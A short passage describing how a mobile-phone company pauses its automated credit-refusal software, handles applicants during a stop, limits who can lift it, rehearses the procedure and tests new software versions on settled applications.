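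During a stop, the system can keep accepting applicants. Checking each day's 400 refusals by hand would take 80 hours, so the company offers those applicants a contract without a handset, which limits its losses while they wait. Any clerk can order a stop, but only the head of credit can lift it. The company rehearses the procedure twice a year and records how long it takes. It also runs several hundred settled applications through each new version of the software before letting it refuse anyone.
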